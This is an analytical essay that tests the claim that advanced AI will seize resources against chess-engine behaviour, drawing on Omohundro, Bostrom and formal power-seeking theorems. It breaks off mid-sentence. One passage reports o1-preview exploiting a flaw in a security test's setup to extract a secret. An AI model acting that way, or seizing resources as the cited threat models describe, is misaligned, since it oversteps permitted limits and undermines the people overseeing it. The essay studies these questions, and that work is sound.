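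Yudkowsky wrote about Stockfish 16, which came after most of these changes, so a fixed price for each pawn can't be the whole reason for its tenacity. Its programmers have also given it a rule against wasting time. As a contributor to *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* explains, Stockfish lowers its score, v, as the game goes on without a capture or pawn move:

v → v − v × n/212

where n counts the moves by both players since the last one. After 90 such moves, an advantage of 10 shrinks to about 5.8. Stockfish would then prefer a pawn move that cut the advantage to 8, because the pawn move resets the count. In that situation it gives up part of its lead to make progress, and it does so because of a line that its programmers wrote.

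Which engine is simpler therefore depends on what its designers start from. Designers who start with Stockfish have to add a rule to make it give up surplus pawns, while those who start with an engine trained only on results have to add something, such as the moves-left output, to make it keep them. Lc0's network is complex, but its objective is simpler than Stockfish's score, and that objective produced the version that gives up surplus pawns. Yudkowsky's claim is wrong as a general claim about strong chess engines. It may still be true that the strongest engines keep their surplus pawns, since Stockfish now dominates engine tournaments, but that does not show that keeping them is what makes Stockfish strong.

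### Whether success saturates outside chess

The prediction about sunlight could still hold without this example. Lc0 had already removed every black pawn and piece when it left the knight to be taken, and Stockfish was just as lost after capturing it. Lc0 became careless only after it had taken what it needed. If an AI system did the same, people would want to know what it took on the way to success, and its carelessness with the leftovers would be little comfort to them.

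An agent that is indifferent to a resource also has no reason to take it or to leave it alone. Lc0 was neither protecting its knight nor trying to lose it, and the knight lasted until move 143. Suppose humanity depends on something the agent does not need, and each of the agent's decisions has a 1 percent chance of accidentally destroying it. After 300 decisions, the chance that it still exists is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

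Developers may not leave such indifference in place. Yudkowsky expects AI companies to replace an easygoing system with one that does more, because the second is more profitable. He points to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024 after training it to solve hard problems. In a security test, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model used a flaw in the test setup to start a new copy of the program and make it output the secret text the model was looking for. Lc0's history partly fits Yudkowsky's expectation. Its developers changed it even though it was already winning tournaments, and the change made its wins shorter but not more frequent.

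The o1-preview case doesn't contradict the chess evidence, because the model had not yet succeeded when it looked for another way in. Lc0 was just as persistent while its game was undecided. Training on results can make an agent persistent until it succeeds and indifferent afterwards, so the important question is whether an AI system with goals in the real world would ever reach that success.

Yudkowsky expects training to give AI systems a jumble of many preferences, and argues that at least one of them will probably be a preference that the system can always satisfy a little better by spending "one more erg of energy". That preference alone would make all of the Sun's output worth having. Lc0's moves-left output illustrates part of this argument on a small scale. Once the engine's main objective had levelled off, a second term worth at most 0.1 decided what it did. But the second term also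 levels off, at the quickest checkmate, whereas Yudkowsky's argument needs a preference that never does. No chess engine could provide evidence for such a preference, because the game always ends.

Even an agent with a single goal that it can fully achieve might go on gathering resources. A forced checkmate makes success certain in chess, but an AI system that had finished a task in the world could rarely be that sure, and might use more resources to check its work or guard against interference. How much it gathered would depend on how precisely it estimated its chance of success. Lc0 gave up the knight partly because its estimates were too coarse to reflect the knight's remaining value. A more accurate engine with the same objective would keep the knight even if it improved the chance of success by only a few in a million.

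## Winning from a material deficit against humans

Lc0 could still win after losing a knight in a won endgame because it no longer needed the piece. Volunteers have adapted the engine to the opposite situation, in which it starts without a knight, a rook, a queen or more and has to beat a human who has a full set of pieces. Chess players call these odds games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), five such versions had played just over a million games on Lichess by December 2025, about 698,000 of them without a queen.

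### What people expected

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* (2023), a forum post by Ted Sanders, predicted that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen. Sanders based this on Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. He put AlphaZero at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so starting without a queen would reduce AlphaZero to around 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should score over 99 percent against an opponent at that level.

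An amateur with a Lichess rating of 1200 in blitz (fast games of a few minutes per player) also played Stockfish 14 with the engine missing pieces from the start. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half. When it played without a rook, the amateur needed about 50 games to get a first win. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

The amateur tried to avoid bad blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 percent. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the human has 27 points against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

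Grandmasters also did well against ordinary engines. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes convincingly winning a match against the engine Komodo, which gave him knight odds. Komodo won only the first game, in which Smerdon quickly blundered away his extra piece.

### Teaching an engine to expect mistakes

AlphaZero's method trains a network on games between equally strong players, where a side that starts without a queen has almost no chance. The network's value output for that side should therefore be close to −1 whichever move it plays, so the search has as little basis for choosing a move as it does in a won endgame.

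Starting without some pieces also puts a network in positions unlike those it was trained on. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that regular networks played worse the more pieces they were missing. Without bishops, they seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected pawn weaknesses that the bishops would have covered.

The first remedy was a setting called contempt, which makes Lc0 evaluate positions as if it were stronger than its opponent. In early 2024 the knight-odds version assumed an advantage of 450 rating points. With contempt, the engine played more reasonable openings and avoided forced exchanges.

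Volunteers then trained networks specially for odds games. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who tunes the odds engines and runs them on his home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network was trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. In the training games, Lc0 starts a piece down against a network that imitates human play, and the two never swap sides. The new network learns strong play for one side and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

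The search was still a problem, because it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. In an invented example, a move that sets a trap is worth +0.4 to the engine if the human makes the natural reply and −0.9 if the human finds the refutation, while a dull alternative is worth −0.6. An ordinary search gradually concentrates on the refutation, so the trap's value falls towards −0.9 and the engine plays the dull move.

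Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed this by freezing the opponent's replies early. If the natural reply has received 60 percent of the visits by then, it keeps 60 percent however long the search goes on. The trap is then worth 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.12, and the engine plays it. Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
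|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, giving the ordinary search more time made it play worse, because it found refutations of the moves that offered its best chances. Joshi credits the new search with a gain of about 150 rating points against humans online.

With these changes, the engine still optimizes for the result of the game, but it estimates that result against an opponent who makes mistakes. None of the changes assign a value to material.

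### Results against strong players

Lc0 was already very strong at knight odds before the special networks. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its performance on the FIDE (international chess federation) rating scale at 2630 in rapid games, with at least five minutes per player plus five seconds per move, and 2700 in blitz. In about 180 bullet games, with roughly a minute per player, it won 178 and drew 2 against opponents who averaged 2560.

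Sadler reports that in early 2024 the engine, playing without its queenside knight, scored 472.5 points from 511 bullet games, 505 from 551 blitz games and 57 from 61 rapid games, or 92 to 93 percent at each speed. Different people probably played at different speeds, so these percentages are hard to compare and don't show the effect of the clock.

Results from matches and larger sets of games since then are as follows, from the engine's side:

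| Missing | Opponent | Speed | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly blitz | 2, 2, 6 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly blitz | 6, 7, 1 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Classical (an hour or more per player) | 1, 5, 2 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Blitz | 13, 2, 1 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Blitz | 7, 5, 2 |
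| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly blitz | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem tournament, average rating 2166, November 2025 | Classical | 18, 8, 5 |
| Queen | Players with Lichess bullet ratings over 3000, to January 2025 | Bullet | 338, 50, 58 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025), so the special network that the engine used against Liang probably explains most of the difference between their results. Benjamin beat the same network with an hour per game. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost a set of blitz games at knight odds by 8.5 to 0.5 (Kaufman's posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). Nakamura's 12.5 percent was good compared with the 4 percent that other players in the top 50 had scored in 80 games (Kaufman, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*,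 2025). Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more of a difference than it did.

In the newest challenge, the engine Leela gave up its queen in return for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize in March 2026 for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14 after losing on the first day. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, because it played for blocked positions where the human could hardly make progress without giving some material back.

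Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that results from such fast games prove very little, since anyone can overlook something simple. Kaufman accepted that the engines would perform several hundred points lower in long games. The Jerusalem tournament is the best available answer to this objection, because the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move and were playing for prize money. The engine moved at blitz speed and still won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook. Nobody beat it at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with over 90 percent. However, first-round winners moved on to knight odds, so the most successful players stopped playing at rook odds.

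### Who keeps playing

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) covers larger handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks, and weaker players. It plots results from Lichess by handicap, time control and the human's rating. Gillen thinks the data overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing stay interested. Players also copy the engine's fast pace and play worse than they do against humans. One commenter said they had resigned more readily than usual because the games were unrated and the engine always accepted a rematch.

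One person also distorted the figures by playing over a thousand games against the version without a queen and both rooks, which caused a spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499. Gillen's estimates of the engine's rating at each handicap seemed a couple of hundred points too high, and those for the smallest handicaps were worse because too few strong players had taken part. The data are good evidence that the engine can overcome large handicaps, but they don't reliably show exactly how large.

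### Which expectations held

Sanders's forecast was reasonable for the first queen-odds engine, which relied on contempt alone. Its developers put it at about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games, which is not far from 1500 FIDE because Lichess ratings run higher. Within a year, the special networks made the engine much stronger. In the bullet games in the table, the version without a queen scored 81 percent against some of the fastest players on the site. By December 2025, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even with it in blitz.

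A grandmaster should therefore still be the favourite in blitz, though not by a wide margin. The forecast is wrong for one-minute games but probably holds for slow ones. As of January 2025, the best players came out ahead with just two minutes per game, or one minute plus an extra second per move, and Kaufman, at 78, generally beats the queen-odds version in rapid. The forecast was also about AlphaZero itself, which probably has the same weaknesses in odds games as the regular Lc0 networks. The weakest part of the argument was the assumption that each pawn is worth a fixed 200 rating points. Lc0's developers estimate that each further point of handicap lowers their odds engine's rating by about 70 points.

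The amateur's success does not carry over to the new odds engines either. Kaufman says players below FIDE master, one title below international master, generally can't win a blitz match against them at queen odds. The short time limit may explain some of the difference, but the engines also play much as the amateur had guessed a human grandmaster might, giving odds better than Stockfish does by choosing traps that suit the opponent.

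The amateur also concluded that some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, and this still looks right. A commenter on Gillen's post who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess beat the engine after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. The engine had so few pieces that the commenter could check every threat and keep trading pieces.

### What a piece is worth against whom

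The stronger the opponent, the more extra skill a player needs to make up for a missing knight. The missing knight decides a game between two perfect players but hardly matters between two children who both leave pieces undefended. Kaufman has estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds.

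Pav estimates piece values with a formula that puts skill and material on one scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βₛ(s₁ − s₂) + β_R(R₁ − R₂) + …

Here p is the first player's chance of winning, s₁ and s₂ are the players' ratings, and R₁ and R₂ are their numbers of rooks, with similar terms for the other pieces. A large enough rating lead can offset a missing rook. But the formula gives a rook the same weight at every skill level, and Pav notes that skilled players make better use of extra material.

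More time to think helps a human opponent much as more skill does. At rook odds, the engine's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters and 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem, a difference of almost 600 points. This figure is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different. But Kaufman estimates that a classical match would be even against a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds, a difference of only 200 points. Giving the opponent an hour or more to think therefore seems to have hurt the engine more than giving up a rook instead of a knight.

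A piece also has to be usable. The amateur found that the extra rook sat in the corner for most of the game, and until it came out the two sides fought on nearly equal terms. Kaufman's estimates from the odds games are consistent with this. In the starting position, if the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook only 4 and a queen 8.

A stronger agent needs fewer resources to get the same result from a weaker opponent, but it may still be careful with those it has. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square just to avoid exchanging it. Kaufman argues that the side with less material should avoid equal trades against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

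An even exchange doesn't change the deficit, so an agent that cared only about the difference in material would be indifferent to it. The odds engine avoids even exchanges because it uses its remaining pieces to create problems for the human. An agent that never gave up material would avoid exchanges too, but Kaufman also notes that the engine is generally willing to sacrifice material for vague compensation. Together, the two habits fit conditional acquisition. This evidence is less clear than AlphaZero's, because people chose the contempt settings and wrote the opening moves partly to avoid exchanges.

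Winning without a queen also doesn't show whether the engine would have given one up, because its operators removed the piece before the first move, whereas AlphaZero chose its sacrifices against Stockfish. A more useful test would count how often the odds engine passes up chances to win material back in order to keep its pieces active.

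## Whether a sacrifice gives up resources or converts them

An odds engine that passes up a pawn to keep its pieces active has not obviously given up resources. A defender of the resource-acquisition thesis can say that active pieces are a resource too. On this view, AlphaZero's sacrifices are investments that exchange pawns for mobility, space and a restricted opponent. A company that spends cash on a factory has less money than before, but this doesn't show that it has no interest in resources. If AlphaZero's sacrifices are similar, they show only that it prefers some resources to others.

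### Activity as a resource

Piece values partly reflect mobility. On an empty board a knight attacks 5.25 squares on average, a bishop 8.75, a rook 14 and a queen 22.75, which is the same order as their values in pawns. Tomašev and colleagues attribute the shifts in piece values under altered rules to changes in how far pieces can move. A player who gives up a rook stuck behind its own pawns loses the 5 points assigned to an average rook but very little mobility.

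Chess programmers have long counted mobility as a separate asset. According to *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (2020), classical Stockfish calculated a mobility score from the number of moves available to each piece and added it to the material score. AlphaZero's network also learned to give weight to mobility, though later in training than material. Silver and colleagues used the language of investment when they wrote of AlphaZero recouping its sacrifices in the long term.

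The opponent's mobility matters as well. *Game Changer* has a section on reducing it, and Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge's *Game Changer the AlphaZero Squeeze* compares this habit of AlphaZero's with the play of former world champions Tigran Petrosian and Anatoly Karpov. In the game with the trapped queen, Stockfish led on material only because of that queen, which it could hardly use. Not counting the queen, AlphaZero led by 21 points to 16.

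### Power as average success

The reply needs a definition of what AlphaZero is supposed to be gaining. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a function R that gives a reward to every state the agent can be in. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

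Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay, and E is the average over many possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns a total over many steps into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can keep a token or give it up. If it keeps the token, it moves to state A and stays there. If it gives the token up, it moves to state B, where it can stay or move on to state C for good. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that settles in a state with reward r from the next step onwards collects γr + γ²r + …, or γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the fraction in the formula, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves r, so a state's power is the average of the highest reward among the states where the agent can settle.

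From A the agent can only get A's reward, which averages 1/2. From B it can take the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3 because the chance that both are below x is x². Giving up the token therefore raises the agent's power from 1/2 to 2/3. If the agent is patient, giving up the token is also the right choice for two out of three goals, since A is the best of the three states only a third of the time.

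This result depends on the offer expiring, as the chance to make a particular sacrifice in chess usually does. If the agent could keep the token now and still give it up later, A would lead to all three states, and its power would be 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards. Keeping the token would then give the agent more power, but giving it up at once would still be better for two goals out of three, because an agent that wants to end up in B or C would get there a step sooner. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same four figures to show that the best action does not always bring the most power.

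The result also depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded A and nothing else, A would have a power of 1 and B a power of 0. Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling each goal's rewards among the states in every possible way and comparing how often each state has more power than the other. They prove that, under certain symmetries, states with more options have more power more often. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this is a result about keeping options open, not about pursuing power.

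### One goal and two players

This definition of power averages over goals, but AlphaZero has only one, so its power in a position is the best result it can get from there. Against a perfect opponent, the position already determines that result, and no move can improve it. A sound sacrifice would therefore leave a player's power unchanged, and an unsound one would lower it.

Turner and colleagues recognise that real agents don't play perfectly. Someone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version of the definition that uses the best strategy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. AlphaZero's power would then be close to its value estimate. Because AlphaZero chooses moves for their higher estimates, nearly every sacrifice it chose would look like a gain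 in power, and calling it one would add nothing to the statement that AlphaZero plays to win.

Averaging over many goals also fits chess badly. Turner and colleagues show that in Pac-Man, most goals make it best in the long run to avoid the "game over" screen, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Checkmate also ends the game and rules out every other ending, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal would tend to avoid it, whereas AlphaZero plays for it.

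Their theory also covers only one agent. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends it to several players by defining a player's power as the best result that player could expect if the others kept their current strategies. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, two beginners can both have a power close to +1, because a perfect player in either seat would beat the other beginner. The two values always sum to at least zero, and to exactly zero only when neither player could do any better. As players improve, power becomes scarce, and a gain for one side tends to mean a loss for the other. This supports the reply, because it gives a reason to count restricting the opponent as a gain. It also fits the odds games, in which the engine's chances come from human mistakes.

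A sacrifice might count as a gain in power whatever the player's goal is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, calls one situation more powerful than another if the agent can bring about everything it could in the other and something more. Few sacrifices meet this standard. Giving up a rook, for example, lets the player reach some new positions but rules out others, including most of those in which the player still has the rook.

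Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof uses two options that translate easily into the three results of a chess game. The player can either rule out one result and leave the other two equally likely, or make one result three times as likely as each of the others.

| | Rule out one result | Favour one result |
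|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if a draw is enough | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of success if only a win will do | 50% | 60% |

A player who needs a draw should choose a solid move over a risky sacrifice, while a player who must win should choose the sacrifice. Which move gives the player more power therefore depends on the result the player needs. Tarsney notes an exception for agents that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome, since it would help with almost any goal.

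### Sacrifices that leave fewer options

Some sacrifices reduce the options on both sides. Forcing moves are useful because they leave little choice, and *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) defines a combination as a series of mostly forcing moves that includes at least one sacrifice and ends in an advantage or checkmate that the opponent can't prevent.

An old pattern called smothered mate is an extreme case. Suppose White has a king on g1, queen on c4, knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black has a king on h8, rook on d8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White gives check by moving the queen to g8, and Black's only legal move is to take it with the rook. White's knight then gives checkmate from f7, because Black's own pieces occupy every square next to the king.

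Before the sacrifice, White has 37 legal moves, and Black would have 16 if it were Black's turn. After Black takes the queen, White has 12 and Black would have 9. White has gone from 8 points ahead in material to 1 behind, and its lead in legal moves has shrunk from 21 to 3. Although this is only a sham sacrifice, White has given up the queen to win the game, not to gain another resource.

Zugzwang shows that having moves is not always an advantage. A player is in zugzwang when every legal move makes their position worse and they would rather pass, which the rules forbid. In a famous game in Copenhagen in 1923, Aron Nimzowitsch gave up a knight for two pawns and a grip on Friedrich Sämisch's position. Five moves later Sämisch resigned with 27 legal moves available and a point more material than Nimzowitsch. Moving a piece would have lost material, and Nimzowitsch could wait with his king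 until White's harmless pawn moves ran out. (Whether this was a true zugzwang is disputed, because Nimzowitsch was also threatening to win the queen.)

Zugzwang is a problem for measuring power by counting moves, but not for Turner and colleagues' definition. Their formula uses only the value of the best available course, so 27 bad moves are worth no more than one, and the right to pass would be a gain. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that more options can also be a burden because considering them takes effort. This applies to AlphaZero, since each plausible extra move takes simulations away from the others.

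### What would count against the reply

If certainty counts as a resource, every sacrifice would count as acquiring resources. A defender could say that the queen in the smothered mate was exchanged for certainty, but by the same reasoning a failed sacrifice would acquire a chance to attack, and giving away every piece would acquire a simpler position. Gallow makes a similar complaint about defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Power is then useful by definition, but in the same way that free birthday candles are.

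AlphaZero learned to value material early in training. This seems to support the acquisition thesis only if a different result would have counted against it, because evidence cannot support a claim that no result could contradict.

Testing whether a sacrifice converts resources requires choosing the measure of resources before looking at the games. One option is mobility, which can be measured by counting legal moves. *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings* (2026) instead adds up the squares attacked by each of a player's pieces, excluding the king and pawns. A square counts once for each piece attacking it, and all squares have equal weight. If sacrifices convert resources, then after a real sacrifice the player's total should rise or the opponent's should fall before the game is decided. The conversion claim would be wrong about a sacrifice if the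 player's material and mobility both stayed down, the opponent's mobility did not fall, and the player's expected score was still higher.

*Statistical analysis of chess games* (Barthelemy, 2023) comes closest to such a test. Barthelemy plotted the number of legal moves through a game that Mchedlishvili lost to Van Foreest at the 2022 Chess Olympiad. On move 24 Van Foreest, playing Black, put a rook on a central square where a knight could take it. After White took the rook, a black pawn recaptured, which opened a long diagonal for one of Black's bishops. Barthelemy identifies this as the turning point, after which Black's advantage in space became important.

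Barthelemy prints the game's moves, so anyone can check the effect. The counts below treat each side as if it were that side's turn to move, and they use the rule for attacks in *Slow structures*.

| | Material (White, Black) | Legal moves (White, Black) | Attacks (White, Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sacrifice | 35, 35 | 45, 32 | 51, 39 |
| After the pawn recaptures | 32, 30 | 34, 34 | 40, 35 |
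| Six moves later | 31, 28 | 27, 42 | 34, 42 |

This sacrifice does look like a conversion. Six moves after it, Black was 3 points behind in material but well ahead on both measures of activity. The immediate effect, however, was mostly on White, who lost eleven legal moves and eleven attacks. Black gained only two legal moves and lost four attacks, because it no longer had the rook's.

It is a single game between humans, which Barthelemy picked as an illustration. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for AlphaZero's sacrifices. Barthelemy includes AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, where the number of legal moves averages about 25, but does not separate the positions that follow a sacrifice from the rest. Hundreds of the games are public, and a short program could do the counting.

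Testing whether AlphaZero's sacrifices convert material into mobility would need some care. In Stockfish's games, the number of legal moves typically rises from 20 to 40 over the first 20 moves and then falls back to 20 over the next 20, so mobility would rise after an early gambit even if the gambit achieved nothing. Barthelemy also found, in 2,977 rapid and blitz games, that the winner generally ends up with more legal moves. A study of only AlphaZero's wins would therefore find greater mobility whether or not the sacrifices had caused it.

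Even a careful count of resources would need a common unit. To say that AlphaZero came out ahead overall, someone has to decide how many squares make up for a pawn. If the answer is however many improve its winning chances by the same amount, every good sacrifice is once again a net gain by definition. Stockfish 8 offers a way to avoid this circularity, because its programmers assigned values in pawns to mobility, king safety and many other features before AlphaZero existed. If a sacrifice scored badly by those values but AlphaZero rated it highly, it would be hard to call it an accumulation of resources.

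Vachier-Lagrave had the impression that Stockfish's scores were late to reflect the danger. If he was right, some of AlphaZero's sacrifices may have gone many moves without a net gain, even with mobility counted. But these scores came from Stockfish's search, and a proper test would use its evaluation of each position without any search.

Lc0's abandoned knight is a clearer case of giving up a resource, because Lc0 got no activity in return and its score still rose. Lc0 arguably no longer needed the knight, but not needing it is different from exchanging it for something else.

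## What the chess evidence implies for resource-acquiring AI

Lc0 gave up a knight, which would refute any theory that capable agents never give up a resource. The prediction that advanced AI will acquire resources comes mainly from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so the first question is whether either of them holds such a theory.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom predicted

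Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot that, unlike AlphaZero, can act in the physical world. Its goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would want more computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors. He argues that it would break into computers and rob banks because nothing in its goal counts against either.

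Omohundro's reasoning about the robot treats resources as means to its goals. He defines a drive as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. In a 2008 talk (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he expected a drive towards resources because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals. He also said that a rational agent tries to avoid losing resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". A sound sacrifice brings a compensating benefit, so a rational agent has no reason to avoid it.

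Omohundro's theory even predicts sacrifices. His resource balance principle says that a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would be equally useful in every part. If one part would gain more than the others, the system shifts resources to it. Suppose a player can use a move either to save a pawn, which adds 0.05 to the value of the position, or to attack, which adds 0.15 (both numbers are invented). A player following the principle would attack and lose the pawn.

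In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. Most people file tax returns, which keeps them out of trouble whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Bostrom thinks whether an agent gathers resources depends on how hard they are to get. An agent without efficient technology for gathering them may not find it worth the effort, and a latecomer may have nothing left to take.

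However, Bostrom expects acquiring resources to become far easier. After a single launch, a probe that builds copies of itself from the material it finds could settle a large part of the observable universe. Even marginally useful resources would then be worth acquiring. A superintelligence whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the extra resources to plan better or build stronger defences.

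Bostrom extends this to an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to count them again, and then to check the count. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as it has nothing better to do. He again attaches a condition, which is that the extra resources must have no relevant downside.

Both authors therefore predict that agents will acquire resources under certain conditions, and AlphaZero's sacrifices contradict neither of them. They also expect those conditions to hold most of the time, and some of their sentences sound unconditional out of context. For example, Omohundro writes that systems will in general be motivated to acquire more resources, if necessary by theft or murder. The sacrifices are evidence against reading such sentences as unconditional. To challenge the theory itself, a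 critic would have to show that the disadvantages of holding resources often outweigh the benefits.

### When an agent takes resources and when it leaves them

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, worked out these conditions in a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions, one of which might contain humanity. Each region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

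U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions. Its options in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and its actions may consume or produce resources. It follows the plan with the highest final utility. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every possible state of the region.

The model depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for a region that never loses the resources put into it and at some point produces new ones. Their real-world example is solar panels, which collect enough energy to replace what was used to make them.

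Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and that its best overall plan leaves enough resources unused to carry it out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one best plan then takes resources from the region. This means only that the agent loses nothing by taking them. They prove that every best plan takes some under a further condition: the region's resources would let the agent get a better result in the other regions than it could get there without any outside resources.

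Even an agent that cares about the region may take resources from it. Let u be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without those resources, and let Δu be the most that the region's state can matter to it. Every best plan then takes the resources if they allow a result above u + Δu elsewhere. Suppose u is 100 and Δu is 5. If the resources raise the result elsewhere to 108, they are worth taking whatever happens to the region. If they raise it only to 103, the agent may leave the region alone, depending on how much damage taking them would do.

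So an agent in this model leaves resources where they are if extracting them costs more than they yield, if it could not use them to improve anything, or if it cares enough about the place they come from. It will also trade with a region's inhabitants for as long as trade pays better than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the cost of extraction would protect Earth, where each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times that in plants and other living matter. Pointing to the much greater resources elsewhere doesn't help, because the agent can take both. (Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight makes the same point.)

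They illustrate the model with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields a unit of energy, and the agent can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose there are two regions of three bits each, and the agent cares only about the second. If the second region starts as 0, 0, 0, the agent burns all three bits of the first region for the energy to turn the second into 1, 1, 1. If the second region starts as 1, 1, 0, the agent needs only one unit of energy, so it burns one bit of the first region, and its utility doesn't depend on what happens to the other two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares exclude this second case by assuming that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, which amounts to assuming that the agent's objective is not close to saturation.

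### A sacrifice and a won endgame in the model

Keeping or regaining a pawn in chess can take moves that a player needs for something else, since each turn allows only one move. When AlphaZero was a pawn down in the game with the trapped queen, it could have used moves to try to win the pawn back, but it needed them to restrict Black's pieces. In the model, a "cheap lunch" may use only what the best plan leaves over. A pawn that takes two moves away from an attack does not qualify, so the model gives no reason to expect AlphaZero to go after it.

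Chess also violates one of the model's assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources are never harmful, because they only add to what an agent can do. That is roughly true of energy in a battery, but a chess piece always occupies a square, where it may block a rook or, as in the smothered mate, deny its own king the last escape. AlphaZero's captures of its own pawns make sense only because unused material can get in the way.

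Some resources outside chess can also be worth giving up. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. It no longer needs the brain, which takes energy to maintain. Bostrom concludes more generally that an agent may prefer less knowledge and intelligence if these take up too much time, effort or storage.

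In a won endgame, keeping a piece has almost no downside. But if the win is completely certain, no result can be better, so the condition that forces the agent to take resources doesn't hold, and an optimal plan can either keep or lose the knight. Lc0 behaved this way in Brausch's game.

If the knight still adds 0.0005 to the chance of winning, the model's result changes, because every best plan then keeps the knight. Lc0's estimates were too coarse to show such a gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is in effect all-knowing, and that the model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited abilities would start to gather resources. But they expect a powerful system to do what the ideal agent does if it can work out how.

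### Which evidence could reveal a weak preference for material

The sacrifices can't rule out that an engine also values material slightly for its own sake. The table compares what the engines did with what a hypothetical agent would do if it valued the result of the game plus 0.001 for each point of material it holds.

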